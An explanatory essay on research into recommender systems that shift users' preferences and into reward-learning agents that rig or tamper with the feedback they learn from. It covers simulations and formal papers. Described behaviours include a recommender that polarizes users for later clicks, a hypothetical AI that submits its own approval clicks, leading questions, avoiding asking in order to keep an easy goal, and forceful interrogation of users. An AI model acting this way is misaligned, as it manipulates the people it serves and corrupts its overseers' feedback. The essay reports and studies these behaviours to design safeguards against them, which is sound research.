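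Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that this is already happening. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the central passage, where Russell writes that the best way to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not to show people what they like. In his view, people with extreme political opinions are easier to predict, so the algorithm learns to make opinions more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the results. According to Computing's *Social media*, he repeated the argument in his BBC Reith Lectures and added that these algorithms are already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

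The argument has four steps:

1. What a recommender shows people can change what they want.
2. More predictable people click more.
3. The recommender gives enough weight to later clicks that it will sacrifice some now.
4. Training finds the strategy of changing people.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that current ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, and zdgroff expected noise to outweigh any gain. The system would also gain much more by showing people what they already like to click on.

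A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation, that the recommender shows extreme political content because it gets clicks now, and people become more extreme as a side effect. If so, the recommender would show the same content even if extreme views made nobody more predictable. To tell the explanations apart, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that is likely to get a click and one that is less likely to but polarizes the people who do click on it. An algorithm that maximizes only immediate clicks would never choose the polarizing item.

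Commenters in the forum discussion also questioned what counts as changing a preference. zdgroff pointed out that someone who discovers a new channel may watch its later videos without wanting anything different from before. Ozzie Gooen thought the line between information and preference was thin, and asked which side a disagreement about abortion would fall on.

### Easier to predict or easier to please

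More predictable people do not always click more. Suppose one person clicks on one recommendation in ten and another clicks on nine in ten. Each leaves the recommender with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether they will click on the next one, but the second person clicks nine times as often. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the platform no clicks. A person who would happily watch any of four videos, and picks one at random, clicks every time but leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which video she will choose.

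A recommender that has to guess what a user wants gets more clicks if she is predictable. Suppose she wants either football or cooking each evening, and the recommender can show her only one video. If she wants each half the time, the best guess gets a click on 50% of evenings. If she comes to want football on 90% of evenings, always showing football gets a click on 90% of them, and the uncertainty about what she wants falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. A recommender that can show both videos side by side gains nothing from this change, because one of them always suits her. Russell's second step is therefore more plausible for an app that plays one video at a time than for a page full of choices.

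A click is also weak evidence that the user is glad to have seen something, so a recommender can get better at winning clicks without pleasing users more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

### Polarize first, collect clicks later

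In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ran a simulation similar to the test reallyeli proposed. They use the term *user tampering* for when a recommender manipulates people's opinions in pursuit of long-term engagement. By their definition, a trained recommender exploits tampering if the same training would have taught it to recommend differently in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

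Each simulated user received 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research showing that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

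The recommender was trained with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their response to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them the articles they already preferred.

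A rough calculation shows why planning ahead matters. Showing a strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. Suppose seven right-wing articles are enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Over 30 recommendations, polarizing the user first brings about 18 clicks, while showing left-wing articles throughout brings 12. The polarizing strategy's total catches up only at the 13th recommendation. A *myopic* recommender, which maximizes only its immediate reward, would never start polarizing the user.

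The simulation supports the idea that a recommender may change people for later gain, but offers little evidence that the gain comes from making them more predictable. The recommender did better because polarized users clicked more. A "moderate left" user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article. When that chance reaches its 75% limit, the user clicks two and a half times as often, but uncertainty about each click has fallen only from 0.88 to 0.81 bits.

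Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a crude strategy earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first ten steps and then staying with whichever source had the best record. They conclude that safer strategies can do about as well, although training kept producing one that polarizes users. However, about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the crude strategy probably polarized users a little too, and benefited from it.

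### Would training on a real platform find the strategy?

The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges toward the best strategy. The deep-learning versions used on large platforms lack this guarantee. The result shows that polarizing users increases the recommender's reward in the simulation, but it is weaker evidence that a commercial system would discover such a strategy among millions of users whose lives change.

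Public sources only partly show whether commercial recommenders plan ahead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports that many platforms, including YouTube and Meta, seemed to be considering reinforcement learning for long-term measures of engagement. One of the original motives was to reduce clickbait, which gets clicks but later annoys users. However, optimizing for long-term engagement also gives a recommender an incentive to change the user. In the forum discussion, the commenter Flodorner pointed to a Facebook experiment that used deep reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. Flodorner wrote that the choice of method suggested some planning, but that it was unclear from the published paper whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

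The objection about noise is weaker for larger platforms. Suppose a subtle change in people's tastes raises their click rate from 10% to 10.1%. If clicks are independent, a platform comparing two recommenders needs about 720,000 recommendations from each before the difference reaches twice its standard error. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could detect the effect, but a small website may never do so. Noise is a bigger obstacle within training, because the learning algorithm has to connect a click today with something the user saw weeks ago, among thousands of other influences.

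A platform's owners could also reward persuasion directly. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to make them shift users' political beliefs. Sparr presents the thesis as a warning about future systems, not as proof that this happens now.

### Estimating where a recommender will take people

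*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) presents a way for designers to estimate how a recommender may change its users before they release it.

They tested it on simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle, as are the items of content. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between user and item, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Most users start near 130°. They choose items at random but favour good matches, and over time their preferences drift toward those they expect their feed to satisfy. Since they expect tomorrow's feed to resemble today's, a recommender can shift their preferences by filling the feed with one kind of content.

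Carroll and colleagues gave the circle two attractive spots. Users near 270° choose much more consistently than users near 80°, who choose fairly randomly. Under the paper's choice rule, a user who sees an even mix of content would have an average engagement of about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. The researchers built in this difference to create an incentive to make users more predictable. They assumed that predictable people engage more, and tested whether a recommender would exploit this.

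A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement shifted users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one spot. The myopic recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but much less strongly. When recommendations were random, preferences stayed more spread out and tended to drift toward a different spot.

Real platforms can't observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. For each history, the network estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the choices users made. Designers can then test a new recommender on the network instead of on people and see how preferences change. The network's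 estimates were almost as accurate as those of a method that was given the true rules for how preferences changed.

### The "safe shift" penalty

Even if we can predict how a user's preferences will change, we still have to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe" reference points rather than define a bad change. One is the preferences the user started with, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They measure how well the items each user chose would have suited the user under each set of preferences. They add these two measures to ordinary engagement to get a total score, and train a penalized recommender on all three with equal weight.

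| How well the chosen items suit | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender gets the most engagement, but the users' original selves would not have liked what it gave them. Its total is 35% below the myopic recommender's, which is 40% below the penalized long-term recommender's. The penalized recommender unsurprisingly has the highest total, since it trained on the same three figures that make up the total. Its engagement was also 30% lower than the unpenalized version's, which a company might find hard to accept.

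These results come from training with the simulated users. The penalty also worked when the researchers trained the recommenders on the neural network's imitation of those users. When tested with the simulated users, the penalized recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It underestimated the damage done by the original long-term recommender, giving it a total of 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalized one.

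The penalty also depends on a debatable standard. It applies even when a good recommendation leads someone to love opera, because that person has moved away from both reference points. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will sometimes penalize harmless changes, and that nobody wants a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans similarly point out that judging recommendations by an early model of the user would serve someone poorly if they later became interested in politics on their own.

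*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) holds that designers need to know what people want their own preferences to be. Designers could ask them, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that some of these wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests. For example, a user might want to become someone who spends less time on the platform.

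### Loops that need no plan

Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender changed people even though it could not benefit from doing so. Suppose a recommender always shows what it predicts a person will like at that moment, and she wants cooking videos half the time and football the other half. By chance, the first few cooking videos do well, so the recommender shows more of them, and each one raises the chance that she wants cooking by one percentage point. After 30 cooking videos, she wants cooking 80% of the time, and uncertainty about what she wants has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72.

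*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses this kind of loop mathematically. Its recommender is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from users' responses which item to show in each situation but doesn't plan ahead. The algorithm assumes that tastes are fixed, but the simulated users' tastes shift in response to what they see. The paper treats these shifts as side effects and derives equations for how the recommender and its users change together on average.

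A loop can therefore produce the outcome Russell describes without the third and fourth steps of his argument. Making a recommender myopic, or training it to disregard its influence on preferences, removes its incentive to change people, but it still influences them. The two explanations predict different behaviour before that outcome is reached. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender accepted several poor results to do better later, while a loop never requires the recommender to show something it expects the user to ignore.

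When a recommender's predictions improve, it is hard in practice to tell whether the recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed for other reasons, or the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that earn it more reward. *Solutions to preference manipulation* makes this point about any system that keeps retraining on its users' behaviour. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe the evidence for the first three as mixed and say that almost every paper defines them differently.

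### Forecasts that change their outcomes

Systems whose only goal is accuracy have the same problem, such as the delivery service that made its forecast of noodle orders come true by moving noodles to the top of the menu. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to it and fill it up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any forecast published with authority.

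In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast matches the outcome it causes. In a graph of outcomes against forecasts, a continuous line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

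In machine learning, a forecast that comes true need not be the one with the least error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, showed this in 2020 using a biased coin. Their formulas also fit a video service. Suppose the service shows each cooking fan a "percentage match", its forecast of how likely they are to enjoy a new cooking video. With a neutral forecast of 50%, 70% of fans watch the video. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the share who watch by a quarter of a percentage point. People who dislike cooking respond in the mirror-image way, so the error is the same for both groups.

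| Forecast shown to fans | Fans who then watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The service might start with 70%, the correct figure if forecasts had no effect. It then finds that 75% of fans watch, and retrains. A forecast of 75% leads 76.25% to watch, and further retraining brings the forecast to 76.7%, where it stays. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data it produces doesn't change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

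The forecast with the lowest error is 90%, which is ten points too high, since the outcome then happens 80% of the time. Squared error normally rewards honest forecasts, but here exaggeration lowers the error by making people's behaviour less variable. An outcome that happens 80% of the time has less unavoidable error than one that happens 70% of the time, and this reduction is larger than the error added by overstating the percentage. Ordinary retraining would not find this forecast, because it would adjust 90% down to match the data, but a service that took account of its own influence would choose it.

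The 2020 paper gives conditions under which retraining converges. The most important is that people's behaviour must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. In the example, behaviour moves a quarter as much as the forecast does, so the forecast's distance from 76.7% shrinks by a factor of four each round. The paper also proves that, under similar conditions, stable forecasts lie close to the ones with the lowest error. The incentive to steer people is then small.

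These models leave out much of what Russell worries about. In the basic version, people respond to each forecast as if it were the first they had seen. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this lack of memory makes the problem closer to a bandit than to full reinforcement learning. The basic version can describe how a percentage match sways tonight's choice, but not how a year of videos gradually changes someone's politics. Researchers have since developed versions with memory.

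Influencing users also makes it harder to learn about people in general. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model trained on existing users will work for a wider population when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users deceptively behave as predicted while everyone else does the opposite. The researchers find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

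### What experiments on real feeds have measured

Experiments on real platforms mainly test the first step of Russell's argument, that recommendations can change people. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The treatment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

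About 1,200 of the participants used the chronological feed before the study. Those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election likewise found that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one did not detectably change political attitudes.

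Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by noting that users who discover political activists through the algorithm keep following them after it is switched off, so their chronological feed still reflects the algorithm's earlier choices. A study that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects it had years earlier.

The experiment did not find that the algorithm made people dislike the other party more or changed which party they identified with. It also did not measure how predictable people became, and a political shift is not enough to confirm Russell's claim, because a change of opinion need not make people easier to predict. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 33% of those who stayed with it expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithm. The algorithm moved opinion closer to an even split, which made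 this answer slightly harder to guess for someone who knew only which feed a person used. The uncertainty was 0.92 bits for those who stayed and 0.98 for those who switched. X's recommender knows much more about each user, so this does not show that people became less predictable to the platform.

A second experiment tracked both the recommender and its users. A large short-video platform wanted to discourage people from staying up late, so it promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The effects lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

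Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It rarely showed these users celebrity videos, so it received little evidence that might have corrected the mistake. The campaign forced it to show them more of these videos, users responded, and the recommender kept offering related content afterward. On this interpretation, the recommender picked up tastes that users already had rather than creating new ones. The researchers support this with changes in the feed's content and differences between users who had previously seen more or less celebrity content.

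Clicks alone could not show whether the campaign had changed people's tastes, because someone who had always liked celebrity videos and someone who came to like them during the campaign would leave much the same record. People also chose to run the campaign, so it shows how a recommender learns from an intervention but not whether a recommender would plan one itself.

A direct test of Russell's claim would have to measure predictability. In the forum discussion, zdgroff suggested giving only one of two groups a recommender, then placing both in the same environment to see whose choices were easier to predict. reallyeli objected that the test would not show why the algorithm had changed anyone, since a loop could have the same effect.

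*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) studies the question using Amazon's book recommendations. Its hypothesis is that if companies profit from predictable customers, it should have become harder over time for people to change their preferences. It measures this difficulty with Barrier-to-Exit, which is higher when a recommender makes such changes harder. Barrier-to-Exit is closer to Russell's claim than measures of engagement or polarization are, but outside researchers can see only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses. Amazon could run both of the forum's experiments on its own customers.

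## Reward learners that steer the answer they are given

A recommender that changes its users still has the reward its designers gave it, such as clicks. In *reward learning*, the agent instead infers its reward from people's answers, ratings or behaviour, so if it can influence those people, it can also influence its own goal.

Engineers usually train a model of what people want, then train an agent to satisfy it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns what people want while acting on what it has learned, over one continuous life. This agent isn't rewarded for information itself, but it has a reason to prefer some answers to others because some goals are easier to achieve.

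*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described agents that manipulate the process by which they acquire their values. Researchers also call this *feedback tampering*. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a robot can make paperclips more easily than pencils, so it asks its supervisor a question phrased to get the answer "paperclips". In the second, an AI that runs a city government learns from residents' clicks on a website. It finds that it can submit clicks itself, and soon uses them to approve everything it does.

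*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a small grid world. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, while stepping on certain tiles changes what the program rewards. An ordinary agent does best by making the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both.

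### Asking a parent

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either parent, and that parent's answer decides the career. Banking is the easier goal. A child who has settled on banking gets 10 points for being a banker, while a child who has settled on medicine gets 1 point for being a doctor.

Whether the child can steer the answer depends on what the child believes the parents will say:

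| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

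In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. The child uses the same method as in the other rows, asking a parent and accepting the reply.

To define these terms, let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. After history h, the learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). Write e(h) for the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. The process is *unriggable* if, at every point along the way, the expected final average

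Σₕ P(h | history so far, policy) e(h)

is the same for every policy the agent could follow. If some policy changes it, the process is *riggable*. With only two reward functions, as in the example, this means that no policy can raise or lower the expected final probability of "banker".

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about that. If w stands for a possible world, then

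P(R | h) = Σ_w P(R | w) P(w | h)

When the parents agree, there are two possible worlds, one for each career, and asking either parent reveals which one the child is in. When they answer independently, there is also a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, the child's choice of which parent to ask determines whether the child becomes certain of banking or medicine. No fact about that world fixes the right career, so the process is influenceable even though both parents have the same odds of giving each answer.

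In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while an unriggable one is like a treatment that has no effect on average but may help some patients and harm others.

### Losing for certain

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because the agent's probabilities for the possible worlds follow Bayes' rule, so their expected value after any investigation equals their value before it. The agent can expect an investigation to change its beliefs, but not to shift them, on average, toward a particular answer.

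Riggable processes can lead an agent to behave badly by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career. A child who asks the mother ends up with 10 − 1 = 9 points, while one who asks the father gets 1, so the child asks the mother, giving up a point to change the standard by which it will be judged. Yet asking the father would have been worth 10 points instead of 9 if banking is the right goal, and 1 point instead of 0 if medicine is.

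Armstrong and colleagues prove that, with an unriggable process, the best policy never makes the agent certain to be worse off under every reward function it might learn. They also prove that, for any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy does accept such a loss. An agent with a riggable process may therefore behave well, but only because of the particular reward functions it is choosing between.

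Even a careful investigation can be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, describes an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It can consult two guards, one of whom always lies. The AI works out which guard is honest, and once it is sure, it will accept that guard's answer as final. Suppose it is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The AI can then stop investigating just before it is certain, or use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

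An AI that asks a guard at random and believes the answer is using a proper learning process, because the guard's reply is a fact about the world and the AI learns it. But that fact is a poor guide to what people want.

### Reversing a lesson without rigging it

An agent can reverse its rewards even when the learning process is unriggable. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it plays white but is rewarded if black wins, or the reverse. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps. The agent will choose the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

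The theorem connecting the two properties in the other direction is therefore weaker than it sounds. It shows only that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of worlds, that gives every observation the same probability and has the same average reward function after every history. An agent would behave identically under both.

Armstrong's *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this with a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and takes over whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, as when the parents answer independently, but now there is one fact to discover, the ghost's opinion.

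Without the ghost, learning about one parent can upset the balance. If the child reads in the mother's diary that she favours banking, the child knows she will say "banker", while the father is still equally likely to give either answer. The child can now improve the odds of a preferred answer by choosing whom to ask, so the process has become riggable. Reading the ghost's diary would not have this effect, because it would change the odds for both parents equally. An agent that keeps learning about its sources is likely to often find evidence like the mother's diary, so designers can't rely on a balance that depends on the agent's ignorance.

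### Pointless questions and convenient silence

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a four-by-three grid. The agent starts in the second square of the middle row, with the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Money lies just north of the agent and a stethoscope just south. Reaching the money earns 10 points if banking is the goal, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 point if medicine is the goal. The agent loses 0.1 points with every move. Before asking anyone, the agent gives each career a probability of one half.

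They used Q-learning to train a standard agent, which accepts the first answer it hears, and a *counterfactual* agent, which treats as correct whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores, measured against the mother's answer and averaged over 1,000 runs.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
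|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, at even odds | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, training has in effect taught the standard agent what the mother will say, but it walks over to her anyway, because banking counts as its goal only after it hears her answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and saves four moves. The standard agent's detour is a certain loss of the kind the theorem describes, since going straight north would be better for it under either career.

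The second case is more worrying. An agent that has asked nobody values the money at half of 10 points. If it asked, it would hear "doctor", and its best reward would fall below 1. It therefore avoids asking and takes the money. By its own estimate it earns 4.9 points, but as a future doctor it has gained nothing and lost 0.1 points for the move.

The third case is unriggable, and the agent does ask a parent, choosing the father because he is nearer. This is harmless when the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2 points, but when they disagree it follows the wrong advice and gets −0.3. Since they disagree half the time, its true average is 2.45, less than half of what it expects. The counterfactual agent takes the longer walk to the mother and averages 5.0.

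The mother's answer counts as correct here only because the researchers chose her. The experiment shows that the standard agent can depart from a criterion its designers have set, and how much worse it does by that criterion, but it doesn't show that the mother's judgment is best.

### A preference for decisive answers

Unriggability fixes what the agent expects to conclude, but not how certain it will be. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a coin that has landed but that nobody has seen. The agent's reward function depends on which side is up. If the agent looks, it becomes certain of heads or of tails, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50-50, which is one bit of uncertainty. The expected conclusion is the same either way.

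An agent rewarded for knowledge receives this difference as its entire reward. Let the target X be the reward function that the agent will end up with. A certainty reward differs from the information gain I(X; O | a) only by the earlier control term, H(X | a). With two possible reward functions, unriggability means the agent cannot change the probability of either one, so this term is constant and both rewards favour the same actions. But the agent can still increase I(X; O | a) by choosing whichever source leaves it most certain, whether or not that source knows anything.

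*Reward function learning*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes a household robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random. If the robot accepts the first answer it hears, the learning process is unriggable, and the infant's answer removes as much uncertainty as the adult's.

If the better source is also more cautious, the robot will prefer the worse one. In the example of the child choosing a career, suppose the father tosses a coin and announces the result as a firm answer, while the mother thinks it over and says that one career is right with 70% probability. The child believes both parents, and each is equally likely to favour either career, so the expected probability of "banker" stays at 50% whichever parent the child asks. The mother's answer provides 0.12 bits of information about the child's eventual goal, and the father's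 coin toss provides 1 bit, more than eight times as much.

The child would prefer the coin toss even without a reward for information. With no advice, aiming for banking is worth 5 points, half of 10. After the mother's answer, banking is worth 7 or 3 points and is the better choice either way, so her advice leaves the average at 5. After the father's answer, the child gets 10 points as a banker or 1 as a doctor, an average of 5.5. This is an instance of Good's theorem, because the child's learning process counts a coin toss as decisive evidence. These figures are worked examples, not results from the gridworld.

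An uninfluenceable process removes this mistake. If the father's coin has no bearing on which career is right, his answer carries no information about it. But the agent still has reason to seek information by unpleasant means. Everitt and colleagues note that uninfluenceability does not stop an agent from speeding up its learning in undesirable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user about their preferences. The staged test in the dinner example, in which the assistant pretended that the kitchen was closing, works just as well on an uninfluenceable target.

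In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong and a reader disagreed about how dangerous this is. The reader proposed that an AI should ask the questions with the most valuable answers, and thought this would not be particularly manipulative. Armstrong replied that if some series of questions would get a person to request a lobotomy and a life of drugged bliss, the AI would have a reason to find it. The reader answered that if the AI could foresee the reply, the question would have no value as information. If the AI's estimates follow the rules of probability, it can never expect a series of questions to raise the score of a particular outcome. Armstrong pointed out that this is what "unriggable" means.

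Such an AI gains nothing by leading someone to a conclusion it has already picked, but it could still gain from asking questions that push people firmly to one side or the other, if it can't predict which side. Armstrong also noted that when an AI asks people what they want, both the AI and the people learn about the people's preferences, and the people form new ones on the spot. He sees no clean way to separate these effects, and no clear line between manipulating people and helping them make up their minds.

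A similar gap affects a safeguard that Everitt and Hutter describe. The agent may follow a policy only if, for every possible reward function, the probability its reward model assigns now equals the probability it expects the model to assign afterward. This would stop an assistant from persuading everyone to like noodles. But suppose the assistant tosses a coin, then praises noodles after heads and curry after tails until the person is won over. If the odds were even to begin with, the expected probabilities are still 50-50, so the policy passes, even though the coin decides the person's taste and the assistant ends up certain of it.

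### Learning what would have been said

Armstrong and colleagues' own remedy makes any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with three instructions to an AI about a reward written on a piece of paper in an envelope:

- If the AI must maximize the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, it cannot change what the paper says.
- If it must maximize whatever the paper will say in an hour, it can write the message itself.
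- If it must maximize what the paper *would have said* in an hour had nobody switched the AI on, it can still write a message, but doing so does not change the answer to that question.

The general recipe starts with a *default policy*, some fixed way of behaving that nobody has optimized. In each possible world w, the agent works out what it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | w) = Σₕ P(h | default policy, w) P(R | h)

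The result depends on the world and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east to the mother, so the counterfactual agent always treated her answer as correct.

In the dinner example, defining the target as what the person liked *before* the assistant acted made persuasion worthless under either information reward. The counterfactual version extends this idea by also allowing for preferences that would have changed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues used a similar standard for recommenders, asking what users would have come to prefer with random recommendations.

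The remedy takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to simulate what people would have said under the default policy, in principle at every step. It also needs a good causal model of how people give feedback. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can learn such a model if feedback works the same way in the real world as in the imagined one. They also discuss an alternative in which the agent reasons directly about the user's true goal, as in assistance games. The designer must then specify how the user's words and actions relate to that goal, even after the agent has tampered with them. For example, a reward model designed to account for suggestive questions would learn nothing from the answer "paperclips" if the agent's question had suggested it.

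The counterfactual agent may also ignore a user's correction if the user made it because of something the agent did and would have had no reason to make it under the default policy. Everitt and Hutter add that the agent has no way to ask for a particular piece of information. Whether it gets that information depends on whether the default policy would have come across the relevant evidence.

They suggest that a knowledge-seeking policy might be a good default, because it would gather varied evidence. This brings back the original problem in hypothetical form. A knowledge-seeker might interrogate people or stage tests, and the agent would then adopt the goals that people would have stated under such treatment. No real person would be interrogated, but the answers might not be ones that anybody would give freely.

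Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while the agent is running, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" needs exact definitions of "ask" and "parent". Armstrong had earlier suggested accepting a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, and in the 2020 paper he and his colleagues also ask whether some "almost unriggable" processes might be easier to specify and change.

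An uninfluenceable process can also learn the wrong thing. *Reward function learning* points out that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable. So is a process that never learns. Holtman, who proposed the car-factory agent, based an objection on this in a comment on Armstrong's introduction. Suppose the process always concludes that the agent should maximize how much its human teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence that conclusion, but it has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman argues that uninfluenceability does not give the protection its name suggests, and that a safe design must represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the world. The objection is a sound warning about the name, but Armstrong and colleagues claim to protect only what the agent learns, not the people it learns about.

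*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) tries a less demanding approach, in which the agent carries out one action while asking the user to judge another, selected separately. An action that corrupts the user's feedback therefore gets no special credit for doing so. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, agents trained this way performed well without tampering, while standard algorithms had an incentive to tamper. The proof that the method removes this incentive assumes that tampering shifts the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. A leading question usually breaks this assumption, because it favours one answer. The method also needs a lot of feedback, which is expensive to collect from people.

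### Tampering with someone else's teacher

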